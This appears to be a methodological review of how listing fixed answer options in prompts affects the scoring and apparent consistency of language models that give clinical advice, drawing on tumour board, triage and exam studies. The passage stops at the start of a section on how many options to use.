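# Fixed answer options in prompts for clinical language models: easier scoring and the risk of overstated consistency

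## What fixed answer options are and what consistency means

A language model that gives clinical advice takes a written description of a patient and returns text. Text replies are hard to count because two of them can recommend the same operation in different words, so a researcher with a thousand replies has to read them all before computing anything. Many researchers therefore list the permitted answers in the prompt and instruct the model to choose from them. These answers are called *fixed options*. The same question without a list, which the model answers in its own words, is an *open question*.

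Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) used a fixed list of answers in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*. They took 107 cases, mostly cancers of the pancreas and bile ducts, from a Korean hospital's tumour board, the meeting where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists decide on a patient's treatment. Each of four models received every case four times and had to recommend surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance or further evaluation.

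### One case, asked two ways

An invented case shows how a list of answer options can affect a reply. A 64-year-old woman, otherwise fit, has biopsy-proven cancer in the head of the pancreas. The scan shows no distant spread, but the tumour surrounds more than half the circumference of a major vein. What should her doctors do next?

If the question is open, a model might reply that she should have two or three months of chemotherapy, then a new scan, then an operation if the tumour has not spread, and that a surgeon should look at the images before anyone decides. It might add that if she is jaundiced, her bile duct needs draining first. The advice about draining is a conditional answer, because it depends on information not yet given.

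With the five options in the prompt, the model might reply "Chemotherapy" and add a sentence about the vein. The planned operation and the question about jaundice are then missing, or appear only in the explanation, which a scoring program ignores.

If a second open reply recommended "resection after a short course of chemotherapy", a reader would probably call this the same plan as the first. When restricted to the list, a model that would otherwise recommend this plan could choose "chemotherapy" because it is given first or "surgery" because it is the goal.

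### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and leaves the choice to a routine known as the decoder. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of that token is

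*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

A sampling decoder draws each token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws pick the same token.

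| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

The scores are identical in every row, so the fall from 76% to 32% comes entirely from one setting. The effect compounds in a longer reply, because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen. For example, choosing "resection" instead of "chemotherapy" early on can change the rest of the reply.

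At temperature zero the decoder normally takes the top-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw but not all variation. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and a different batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the result. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can swap them. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), says the main reason the output of almost all model services varies is that server load changes, and batch size changes with it. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this numerical noise matters for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 or 1, so it should show most when the model gives competing answers similar probabilities.

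In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) gave small medical models 91 multiple-choice questions on childhood hormone disorders, with random sampling switched off. They then repeated the test with the same models and prompt on a second machine, which had a different graphics card and a newer version of CUDA, the software that drives the card. Each model's answers matched across the two machines on only 45% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model.

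Consumer products add changes that a tester cannot see. Jo and colleagues used the ordinary chat apps, which neither show the temperature nor let users set it. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's software also decided behind the scenes whether a faster or a slower variant of the model would answer. Even a programming interface does not always let testers set the temperature. According to an error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the model in question accepts only the default temperature of 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may also replace a model with a newer version under the same name.

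A single reply is therefore only one of the replies the model might give, so a tester needs several. A *run* is one submission of a prompt to a model in a fresh session. *Consistency* is how often the model gives the same answer across runs of the same prompt. The fresh session matters because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. Jo and colleagues opened a new session for every query, turned off the apps' memory and deleted each session afterwards.

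Two answers count as the same if they reach the same conclusion, whatever their phrasing. Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues (2024) write in *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* that when a model repeatedly reads one patient's account of depressive symptoms, its wording may vary but its diagnosis should not. For open answers, an *adjudicator*, either a person or a second model, has to judge whether two conclusions are the same.

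### Three strengths of constraint

Studies with "fixed options" can differ a good deal in how tightly the list binds the model.

The loosest format lists the options and lets the model explain its choice, as Jo and colleagues did. Only the instruction restricts the model to the list, and some models follow instructions badly. D'Amario and colleagues also asked for a choice plus reasoning. One model they tested, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, chose one of the five options for every question. Another, MedFound-7B, did so for 18.6% of questions. It often invented content, and when it did not, it tended to propose a series of further tests before choosing an option. A cautious clinician might do the same, but this counts as a failure to answer when the list has no option for further tests.

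With a *forced letter*, the model may reply only with the label of one option, such as "B". Checking whether two runs agree then means comparing two characters, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as trivial. However, the record omits any reservation or condition the model might otherwise have included.

Software can also make an answer outside the list impossible, using a method called constrained decoding. As OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains, before each token the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all others to zero. On OpenAI's own test of complicated output formats, a model reached 93% compliance with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added. The simplest version is the "choice" setting in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. According to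 its manual, *Structured Outputs*, the tester supplies a list and the output is exactly one entry from it.

Even then, a model may refuse on safety grounds, or a reply may hit its length limit before it is complete. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, tells developers to plan for both. The block also does not affect whether the chosen entry is right. A model whose preferred advice is missing from the list will still return one of the listed options, and the output will look the same as a confident choice.

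### Four properties that share the name "reliability"

Consistency is easy to confuse with three other properties, partly because authors use "reliability", "stability" and "agreement" for all of them.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency from robustness, which is whether the answer stays the same when the prompt changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) groups formatting changes with paraphrases. For answer lists, the relevant part of robustness is *format sensitivity*, or how much a result changes when the case stays the same but the required answer format changes.

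Average scores can hide a model's sensitivity to format, which only shows up when someone compares its answers case by case. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as accuracy with the reworded prompt divided by accuracy with the original, capped at 1. In the test by D'Amario and colleagues, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B answered 35% of questions correctly under each of two nearly identical wordings, which would give it a perfect score on that measure. Yet its answers matched on only 64% of the questions. When the researchers deleted the letters A to E but kept the options, accuracy barely moved (33%), and the answers matched those to the lettered version on 48% of questions. Gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others.

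Agreement between raters is different from consistency across repeated runs. The raters may be two people sorting the same replies, or a model and a group of doctors. In *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, a blinded reviewer assigned every recommendation to one of four strategies, and the researchers then computed how well GPT-4 matched the board. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* reports 80% agreement between ChatGPT and the tumor board in bile duct cancer, with a kappa of 0.688. Kappa is also the usual statistic for repeated runs, so a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which comparison was made.

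A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. In their outcome measure, Rabanser and colleagues score a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. A model that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while a model that succeeds half the time scores 0. D'Amario and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.3, the model Diabetica-7B chose the same option in all ten runs on 29 questions and was wrong on 16 of them.

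The tumour board cases also show that a more consistent model does not always agree with the board more often. GPT-4o was the least consistent of the four models, but its first answers matched the board's decisions most often, in 72.9% of cases, compared with 67.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, the most consistent. When Jo and colleagues used each model's most frequent answer instead of its first, Gemini 3 Pro matched the board in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 69.3%. They caution that a board's decision is not the only right answer.

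### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* on a case is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. Four runs form six pairs. If three runs give "chemotherapy" and one gives "surgery", three of the six pairs match, so raw agreement is 50%. A study's raw agreement is the average over its cases.

Some of that agreement would arise even if the answers had nothing to do with the patient. A model that recommends chemotherapy to nearly everyone will mostly agree with itself. *Kappa* corrects for this:

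kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two answers would match if each were drawn at random from the model's overall mix of answers. It equals the sum of the squared shares of each answer.

Take ten patients and two runs each. In seven cases both runs say chemotherapy, in one case both say surgery, and in two cases the runs differ. Observed agreement is 8 out of 10, or 0.80. Of the 20 answers, 16 are chemotherapy and 4 are surgery, so expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Had the eight matching cases split evenly, four chemotherapy and four surgery, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but expected agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60. (Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two runs, pools the answers as here. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, uses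 each rater's own mix.)

Jo and colleagues report both figures, and the expected agreement in the last column follows from them by rearranging the formula.

| Model | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.1% | 0.737 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.5% | 0.535 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 0.572 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 0.430 | 44% |

GPT-5.2 has slightly higher raw agreement than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a lower kappa. Its answers vary less from patient to patient, so chance accounts for more of the matches. Raw agreement is well above kappa in every row, and a paper that reports only raw agreement will make the models look more consistent than one that reports only kappa.

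Consistency can also be counted in other ways, and figures from different methods can't be compared directly. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* counts only complete agreement. All three runs were identical in 61 of 90 combinations of case and guideline, or 67.8%. GPT-4o has the same percentage in the table above by coincidence. Counting agreement between pairs of runs would give a figure between 67.8% and 78.5%, with the maximum reached if two of the three runs agreed in every remaining combination.

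All of these figures depend on what counts as a distinct answer, so merging answers into broader categories (*coarsening*) changes them too. With fixed options, whoever writes the list decides this before the first run. Gemini 3 Pro's 87.1% may mean that it repeatedly reached the same clinical judgement. The list may also have raised the figure, since it had only five entries and one of them could have prompted advice the model would not otherwise have given (*cueing*). Or the list could have lowered the figure by splitting one plan, such as "chemotherapy, then surgery", between two labels. Jo and colleagues included the list with every case, so their data cannot show how much of the consistency comes from the model and how much from the list.

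## What fixed options make easier: automatic scoring and a shared vocabulary

When a prompt lists the permitted answers, a short program can do most of the scoring. Otherwise, someone usually has to read the replies. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* describes an abandoned attempt to score open clinical advice automatically. The doctors' reference notes were terse and full of local abbreviations, so methods that count shared words missed advice that meant the same thing. Three clinicians instead rated six models' replies to ten cases on seven criteria, making 1,260 ratings by hand. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024), a script was able to score 35,190 replies because each was supposed to be the name of a colour.

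### From the list to the count

Studies with fixed options mostly follow the same procedure.

1. The tester writes the permitted answers into the prompt and tells the model to choose one. This settles the categories in advance, so nobody has to work them out afterwards from a pile of free text.
2. The model replies. Short replies are cheaper and faster to produce. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, cut every reply off after ten tokens and could run 15,000 queries on an ordinary computer.
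3. A program looks for the choice in the reply. It takes the place of the adjudicator, and of the second adjudicator who would otherwise check the first.
4. The tester decides what to do with replies in which the program found no choice.
5. The program counts. Each answer is now one of a few labels, so it can compare every pair of runs on every case almost instantly.

Finding the model's choice in its reply takes some judgement. Hariprasad's program took the first A, B, C or D that stood alone as a word, so it would count a reply beginning "A beta-blocker would help" as option A. *Performance of DeepSeek and ChatGPT*, which tested models on a Chinese nursing exam, took the first letter if the model had added other characters, but rejected any reply with more than one letter.

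The rule used to extract answers can change which model scores highest. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025; not the Jo of the tumour board study) applied several such rules to five models that write out their reasoning before answering general-knowledge multiple-choice questions. A strict rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is X" put the smallest of three Qwen3 models first and the middle-sized one last. When the rule also accepted variants such as "X is the answer", those two swapped places. Another rule, which took the last single capital letter as the answer, picked up the C of a unit of measurement in one reply.

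Jo, Lee and colleagues addressed this by giving the model its own reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and having it answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points over the best rule for each model, and the three Qwen3 models now ranked in order of size. However, the method needs a second call for every reply, and the researchers acknowledge that the second answer sometimes differs from the model's original answer.

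If a model reaches the same conclusion in every run of a consistency test but words it differently, an extraction rule that matches only some of the wordings will record a disagreement or a missing answer. The problem is often small. *ABCD* (2026) reports that about 98% of replies from most models followed the required format. How testers handle the other replies still matters, and some models produce many more of them.

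### Replies the program cannot score

The content of a text can also keep a model from giving a readable answer. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* used a model called Mistral to label sentences from patients' notes as negative, neutral or positive, and fewer than 1% of sentences ended up without a label. Mistral sometimes gave two labels, no label or a label in the wrong format. It also refused some sentences because of explicit content, such as one about a patient's sexual assault. In about 60% of the failures, its reply described the sentence as incomplete, unintelligible or irrelevant. Failures like these are more common with certain patients and certain kinds of text, so dropping them changes the mix of cases in the test.

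A reply that automatic scoring can't read may be more careful than one it can. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) asked five models to fill in registry codes from patients' records. When the stronger models gave an invalid response, they most often returned no value, frequently explaining that the records held too little information. The two weakest models were more likely to guess. The researchers counted every invalid response as wrong, which is reasonable for a registry that needs a code, but it means a correct guess scores higher than a blank left for lack of information.

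Hariprasad's results show how much the treatment of unreadable replies can matter. Five small open models answered 200 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with each question worded five ways and the temperature set to zero. The study defines "consistency" as the share of the five replies that match the most frequent answer. This measures robustness to rewording, not consistency across runs, but missing replies affect both in the same way. Hariprasad included unreadable replies among the five but never counted them as matches. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, pools only the readable replies.

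| Model | Unreadable replies | Score with unreadable replies kept | Score with unreadable replies dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.8% | 0.776 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.1% | 0.888 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.800 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.5% | 0.698 | 0.78 |
| Meditron-7B | 22.8% | 0.761 | 0.99 |

Dropping the unreadable replies erases the gap between Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2. It also moves Meditron-7B from fourth place to first, with a nearly perfect score. Meditron was trained on a great deal of medical text but not to follow instructions. It answered 30% of these four-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

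On a second set of questions, which called for "yes", "no" or "maybe", 99% of Meditron's replies were unreadable. Its published score was 0.010. Counting only the readable replies would raise the score to 1.0, and treating "unreadable" as a separate answer would make it about 0.99. The same thousand replies could therefore make the model look very unstable or perfectly stable, depending on how unreadable replies are scored.

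Retrying until the model gives a valid answer has much the same effect as dropping invalid answers, but is harder to detect. Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, gave three OpenAI models 150 psychiatry questions with five options each. They sought ten valid answers per question and allowed up to 15 attempts. If a model chose B ten times and gave an unreadable reply five times, the record would show ten identical answers, or 100% raw agreement. With all 15 attempts included and unreadable replies counted as matching nothing, only 45 of the 105 pairs would agree, or 43%. The paper's main text does not report the number of invalid replies, so a reader cannot tell how common they were.

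The prompts also differed between attempts. After an invalid reply, the program added a reminder to answer with a letter from A to E. From the second attempt on, Hanss and colleagues also included the model's earlier answers in the prompt to bring out inconsistency within a small number of trials. They acknowledge that this may have increased the variation or prompted the model to reconsider and improve its answer.

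They measured consistency as the variance of the five options' shares, which ranges from 0 to 0.2 and is hard to compare with results from other studies. Converted to raw agreement between pairs of valid answers, their averages are about 48% for GPT-3.5, 92% for GPT-4 and 94% for GPT-4o. The gap between GPT-3.5 and the other two models is so large that the retry rule alone is unlikely to explain it, but the high figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o deserve more caution.

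Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) went to the opposite extreme in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*. They had models predict whether each of 2,258 students would score above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire, repeating each query ten times. If any of the ten replies failed, they counted the student as an inconsistent case. This rule keeps failures visible but magnifies them. If 1% of replies failed at random, nearly 10% of students would count as inconsistent even if every readable answer agreed. They therefore also reported the failures separately. One model was inconsistent for 23.6% of students and another for 1.5%, although there were only two possible outcomes. The models had returned a probability, which a program converted to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5, so a small change near 0.5 could flip the result.

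*ABCD* replaces a missing answer with a random one. This is defensible when measuring accuracy, because a model that gives no answer then scores about as well as one that guesses. In a consistency test, random replacements would add disagreements that the model never produced.

*Large language models are poor clinical administrators* excluded Llama-3.1-8B from further analysis because 84% to 99.6% of its replies, depending on the task, had formatting errors. A robotics study, *Latency-Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models for Natural-Language Robot Navigation*, allowed at most three attempts with an unchanged prompt and logged any reply that was still invalid as a failure, because unlimited retries "could mask poor behaviour". That concern applies equally to clinical tests.

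Software that enforces the output format can prevent most of these failures. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, had three small models edit 70 hospital admission notes into four fixed fields. With instructions alone, one model's output was still unusable for 18.6% to 21.4% of notes after a retry. With enforcement, all three models returned valid output for every note in every run. However, the task was editing rather than choosing from a list, and the models still differed in how much they wrote and how many of the original numbers they kept. Enforcement would also have made Fuchs and colleagues' stronger models choose an answer where they had left blanks, unless the list included an option such as "not enough information".

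### Readable answers that change from run to run

The disaster triage study had almost no unreadable replies. It dates from September 2023 and tested GPT-4, so its figures are weak evidence about current models, but its design shows more clearly than most that an answer can be easy to score and still unstable.

GPT-4 had to apply START, a protocol that sorts casualties into four groups: red for immediate treatment, yellow for delayed, green for people who can walk, and black for those not expected to survive. Five disaster physicians wrote nine prompts. A script combined each prompt with each of 391 simulated patients, added an instruction to answer only with the colour, and submitted every combination ten times. Of the 35,190 replies, 35,102 (99.7%) contained a valid colour and nothing else.

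Franc and colleagues analysed the replies with a method from factory quality control. Several inspectors measure the same parts several times with the same instrument, and a statistician works out how much of the variation comes from the instrument, the inspectors and the parts. In this study, GPT-4 was the instrument, the prompts were the inspectors and the patients were the parts. *Repeatability* is the variation between runs with the same prompt and patient, and *reproducibility* is the variation that comes from changing the prompt. Despite the names, a high figure for either means the replies were less consistent.

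To calculate repeatability and reproducibility, the researchers numbered the colours from 1 (red) to 4 (black) and took the difference between the highest and lowest number in each set of replies. Repeatability accounted for 14% of the total variation, reproducibility for about 4%, and differences between the patients for 81%.

Those percentages make GPT-4 look steadier than the counts do. It gave the same colour in all ten runs for only 1,735 of the 3,519 combinations of prompt and patient, or 49.3%. In 99 combinations, the ten runs included both red and black. Only 27 patients received the same colour in all 90 runs. The earlier percentages also depend on the mix of patients. A set with a wider spread of injuries would raise the patients' share and shrink the other two, even if the model behaved the same way.

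The small share for prompts is misleading in a similar way. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% with the worst prompt to 72.0% with the best, a large difference for anyone choosing a prompt. The prompt with the most stable answers had the second-lowest accuracy, 54.4%. Franc and colleagues cite an industrial guideline under which a combined share between 10% and 30% makes an instrument acceptable for low-risk uses. They concluded that GPT-4 was not good enough for triage.

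More recent models still change their answers when they choose from a list. In the tumour board study, Jo and colleagues compared each model's second, third and fourth runs with its first and counted the cases where the recommended category had changed, which they call discordance.

| Model | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean discordance | Fleiss' kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.3% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 12.8% | 0.737 (0.64–0.82) |
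| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 22.7% | 0.535 (0.43–0.63) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 26.2% | 29.9% | 28.0% | 0.572 (0.48–0.66) |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 39.3% | 27.1% | 30.2% | 0.430 (0.33–0.52) |

Stopping after two runs would have given a discordance of 24% for GPT-4o, while the third run alone would have given 39%. With 107 cases and five options, a single repeat gives a rough estimate of discordance.

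Discordance also gives the first run too much weight. If a model answers "surgery" once and "chemotherapy" three times, raw agreement is 50% regardless of order, but discordance is 100% if "surgery" came first and 33% if it came later. This probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 does worse than GPT-5.2 on discordance but better on kappa. Its first answers seem to have been unusual, since they matched the board's decision in 48.6% of cases, compared with 66.3% for its most frequent answers.

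The second of those percentages leaves out nine cases in which Claude had no single most frequent answer, for example because its answers split two against two. Between five and ten cases were excluded for each of the other models for the same reason. These exclusions are hard to avoid, but they remove the cases on which a model's answers were most divided.

So a list of five options did not guarantee a stable answer. The list's effect on stability was not measured, because no model received the cases as open questions.

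### The rule behind the label

The five categories needed a further rule because treatment for these cancers often comes in stages. Jo and colleagues classified every combined plan by its first treatment, so chemotherapy followed by surgery counted as chemotherapy. They applied this rule to both the board's decisions and the models' replies, and put the full set of rules in a supplement. The main text does not specify whether a person or a program classified the plans. Either way, at least some of the replies had to be interpreted, so the fixed list did not entirely remove the need for adjudication.

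The rule gives odd results for the invented patient with cancer in the head of the pancreas. A run that recommends chemotherapy and then an operation counts as agreeing with a run that recommends chemotherapy alone, although only the first plan aims to remove the tumour. A run that recommends an immediate operation counts as disagreeing with one that recommends chemotherapy and then an operation, although both aim to remove it. Jo and colleagues point out this second problem when they compare the models with the board, and stress that their figures reflect agreement on the immediate treatment, not on the whole strategy.

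The board's choices were also very uneven, with chemotherapy chosen in 77 cases, surgery in 25, and the other three options in five combined. In practice the models were mostly choosing between two answers, which affects how much agreement would occur by chance.

### What a shared vocabulary adds

A common list of options makes answers from different sources comparable. Jo and colleagues could compare four models from three companies with one another and with a hospital board because all the answers ended up under the same five labels. Without the list, they would first have had to decide whether one model's "systemic therapy" meant the same as another's "FOLFIRINOX", a particular combination of chemotherapy drugs.

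Comparisons with larger groups of clinicians depend even more on fixed options. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compares models' choices with those of the St. Gallen 2025 expert panel on early breast cancer, on questions with anywhere from two options to five or more. The models' first choices matched the panel's in 54% to 64% of questions. Agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when a match with either of a model's top two choices counted and two-option questions were excluded. Ranking a first and second choice is easier with a list than with free text.

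*Large Language Models' Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* compares several models with a large sample of clinicians on the same scenarios. The benchmark was the clinicians' most common answer, which exists only if answers fall into shared categories. The researchers note that where clinicians disagree, the most common answer is a poor guide to what is right.

Because the triage colours have an order, Franc and colleagues could also distinguish a model that switched between red and yellow from one that switched between red and black. Jo and colleagues' five treatments have no such order, so every change counts the same.

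Comparisons between hospitals need a shared vocabulary, and medicine already has several. SNOMED CT, an international terminology for health records, gives each clinical concept a numerical code. A tester could attach a code to every option on a list, and another hospital could then match the options to its own records. Fuchs and colleagues took a similar approach with the codes of the North American Association of Central Cancer Registries, which hospitals use to report cancer cases. Their prompts contained the permitted values for eight items, such as the tumour's primary site and its grade, and the researchers checked the models' answers against trained registrars' entries for 5,939 patients.

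The best models did almost as well on items with many possible codes as on items with few. Their F1 score, which combines missed and false answers into a number between 0 and 1, was about 0.8 for items with fewer than ten possible codes and about 0.77 for items with more than thirty. A standard vocabulary can therefore be much more detailed than "surgery" or "chemotherapy" and still allow automatic scoring, at least when the answer is in the patient's records. The result may not apply to recommending a treatment, which is a different task.

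Codes also made some answers easy to repair. If a model returned the exact definition of a code, Fuchs and colleagues' program converted it to the code. The program also restored a missing full stop in a tumour site code, but it did not accept partial definitions. The rules were narrow enough that another team could apply them and get the same result, which is harder when an adjudicator has to judge what a reply meant.

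However, codes still need instructions for how to use them. Fuchs and colleagues included instructions from a national coding manual in their prompts, along with the permitted values. They analysed tumour grade only for patients diagnosed before 2018, because after that the instructions differed by type of cancer. Similarly, two hospitals could use the same code for "chemotherapy" but disagree about whether it includes chemotherapy given before an operation.

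Two published figures can be impossible to compare if their categories differ. Jo and colleagues warn against comparing their results with the 80% agreement reported for bile duct cancer in the study of primary liver tumours. That study used curated case summaries and coarser categories, and both tend to raise agreement.

### What researchers acknowledge as the price

*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, which tested models on anaesthesiology questions, lists among its limitations that the single-answer format "enables objective scoring but does not fully assess clinical reasoning". It adds that the models gave only the chosen option, so there were no explanations to check for errors or made-up claims.

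The dental study *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o as an Educational Support Tool for the Emergency Management of Dental Trauma* used questions with two possible answers, partly because they were easy to score automatically. Its authors note two drawbacks, that a guess is right half the time and that such questions can hardly represent a complicated clinical situation. Guessing between two answers would also make two runs agree half the time, but the guessing problem they describe is about correct answers.

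Three studies that measure stability directly also do not list among their limitations the possibility that the answer options themselves changed how consistent the models appeared. Hanss and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions are much more structured than real clinical situations, and Hariprasad notes that clinicians often need open-ended reasoning. Jo and colleagues discuss their use of a single hospital and written case summaries, as well as the changing versions of the models.

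## How to write the list of options

### Breadth and overlap

The options should be specific enough for the decision that depends on them. If a hospital wants to know which department a model would recommend first for a patient, "surgery" and "chemotherapy" are enough. These options are too broad if the hospital wants to know whether the model classifies a cancer as curable, because doctors give chemotherapy both before an operation and instead of one.

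When an option is too broad, most answers fall under it. This can also happen for a good reason, for example if most of the patients need chemotherapy. To tell the difference, the tester can read a sample of the explanations for that option and check whether they describe one plan or several. When options are too narrow, the chosen answer switches between two neighbouring options from run to run while the explanation stays the same.

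Overlapping options cause the same switching. The tumour board list had "further evaluation" and chemotherapy as separate options, although a patient may need both. The tester could let the model choose several options, but such answers seem harder to repeat. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested models on thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Depending on the model, consistency between sessions was 93% to 95% on single-choice questions and 72% to 84% on questions that allowed several answers. The two sets contained different questions, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

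Asking two questions separately is often better than combining them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes asking models separately where a patient should seek care and which conditions might explain the symptoms. In early trials, models were less likely to follow the multiple-choice format when asked both questions at once.

### When the right answer is missing

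A list should also cover every reasonable answer. Gaps are hard to notice because models usually pick something anyway.

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the US licensing exam and *JAMA* Clinical Challenges, a journal series that presents difficult real cases and asks what the reader would do next. They drew 1,200 questions from each source, and gave the two OpenAI models 400 of them. One version listed the right answer with one or more wrong ones. In another, the researchers replaced the right answer with "None of the above" and told the models to choose that if they could rule out everything else.

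On the journal cases with three wrong options, the models on average chose the right answer 52.5% of the time when it was listed. When it was missing, they chose "None of the above" 26.0% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. GPT-5.2 did best on both, with 78.5% and 50.7%. The paper's discussion describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but its table shows the highest on these cases. In an earlier test by Bedi and colleagues, which also made small changes to medical questions, some models fell from 80% to 42% correct, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

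A model might choose a wrong option because it never knew the right one. To address this, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, looked at maths problems that a model had solved in every earlier run. They removed the right option, allowed the model to abstain and announced a penalty for wrong choices. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%.

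In maths, a model can work out the answer and check whether it is listed. Treatment questions rarely allow such a clear check, so models may be more likely to choose a wrong option when the right one is missing. Across all problems, solved or not, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 14.4% of the time in maths and 46.5% of the time on questions from mixed subjects, though the two sets also differed in size and number of options.

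It is better to look for gaps in the list before the main test. The tester can ask the model the question without the options for a few dozen cases, put the same cases to a clinician, and see which answers fit none of the options.

### "Other", "not enough information" and "none of these"

"Other" and "none of these" are for an answer that is not on the list. "Not enough information" is for a case description that lacks a necessary fact, and "I don't know" is for a model that cannot decide. A tester who merges these options cannot tell whether the list lacked an answer or the case description lacked a fact.

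The wording of a fallback option also affects how often models choose it. Guo and colleagues tested each phrase in a separate version of the journal cases, where the right answer was not listed and the phrase was the correct choice. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The researchers suspect that training that rewards helpfulness leads models to avoid options that give them less authority, but they did not test this. Exam questions in the training data may also contain "None of the above" more often than "I need assistance".

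In another test, the models could choose "None of the above" or "I don't know". They chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases on average, depending on the source of the questions, and chose wrong answers in 52% to 71%. So a low count of "I don't know" responses is poor evidence that a model was confident in its answers.

An extra option can also change how often a model chooses the others. According to the abstract of *CLEAR*, including "I don't know" increases wrong answers, but the detailed results are mixed. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong choices rose by 3 percentage points on the journal cases and fell by 2 on the licensing questions. With 400 questions and random sampling, shifts that small may be noise. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy, from 61.4% to 55.7%, for a model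 that identifies birds in photographs when "None of the above" was added and the right answer was still listed.

Telling the model when to abstain helps more than only giving it the option. Kim and Jung compared a prompt that mentioned only the penalty with one that told the model to abstain when no listed option was valid. On problems the models had previously solved, the second prompt cut wrong choices from 31.2% to 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and from 23.5% to 12.8% for GPT-5-mini. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

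A model can also fail in the opposite way, by picking "not enough information" for every unclear case. This inflates consistency, because two runs count as agreeing even if one would have asked for a scan and the other for a blood test. A large share of "not enough information" answers in cases where the model's open answers vary suggests this problem. If the model has to name the missing fact, the tester can see whether the runs really agree.

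*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) uses two follow-up prompts for models that chose "Unknown". One removes that option, tells the model that the question can be answered, and asks again. Telling the model this pushes it towards a choice, so these replies should stay out of the consistency count. The other prompt asks whether the question was too difficult or lacked the necessary information.

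### How many options

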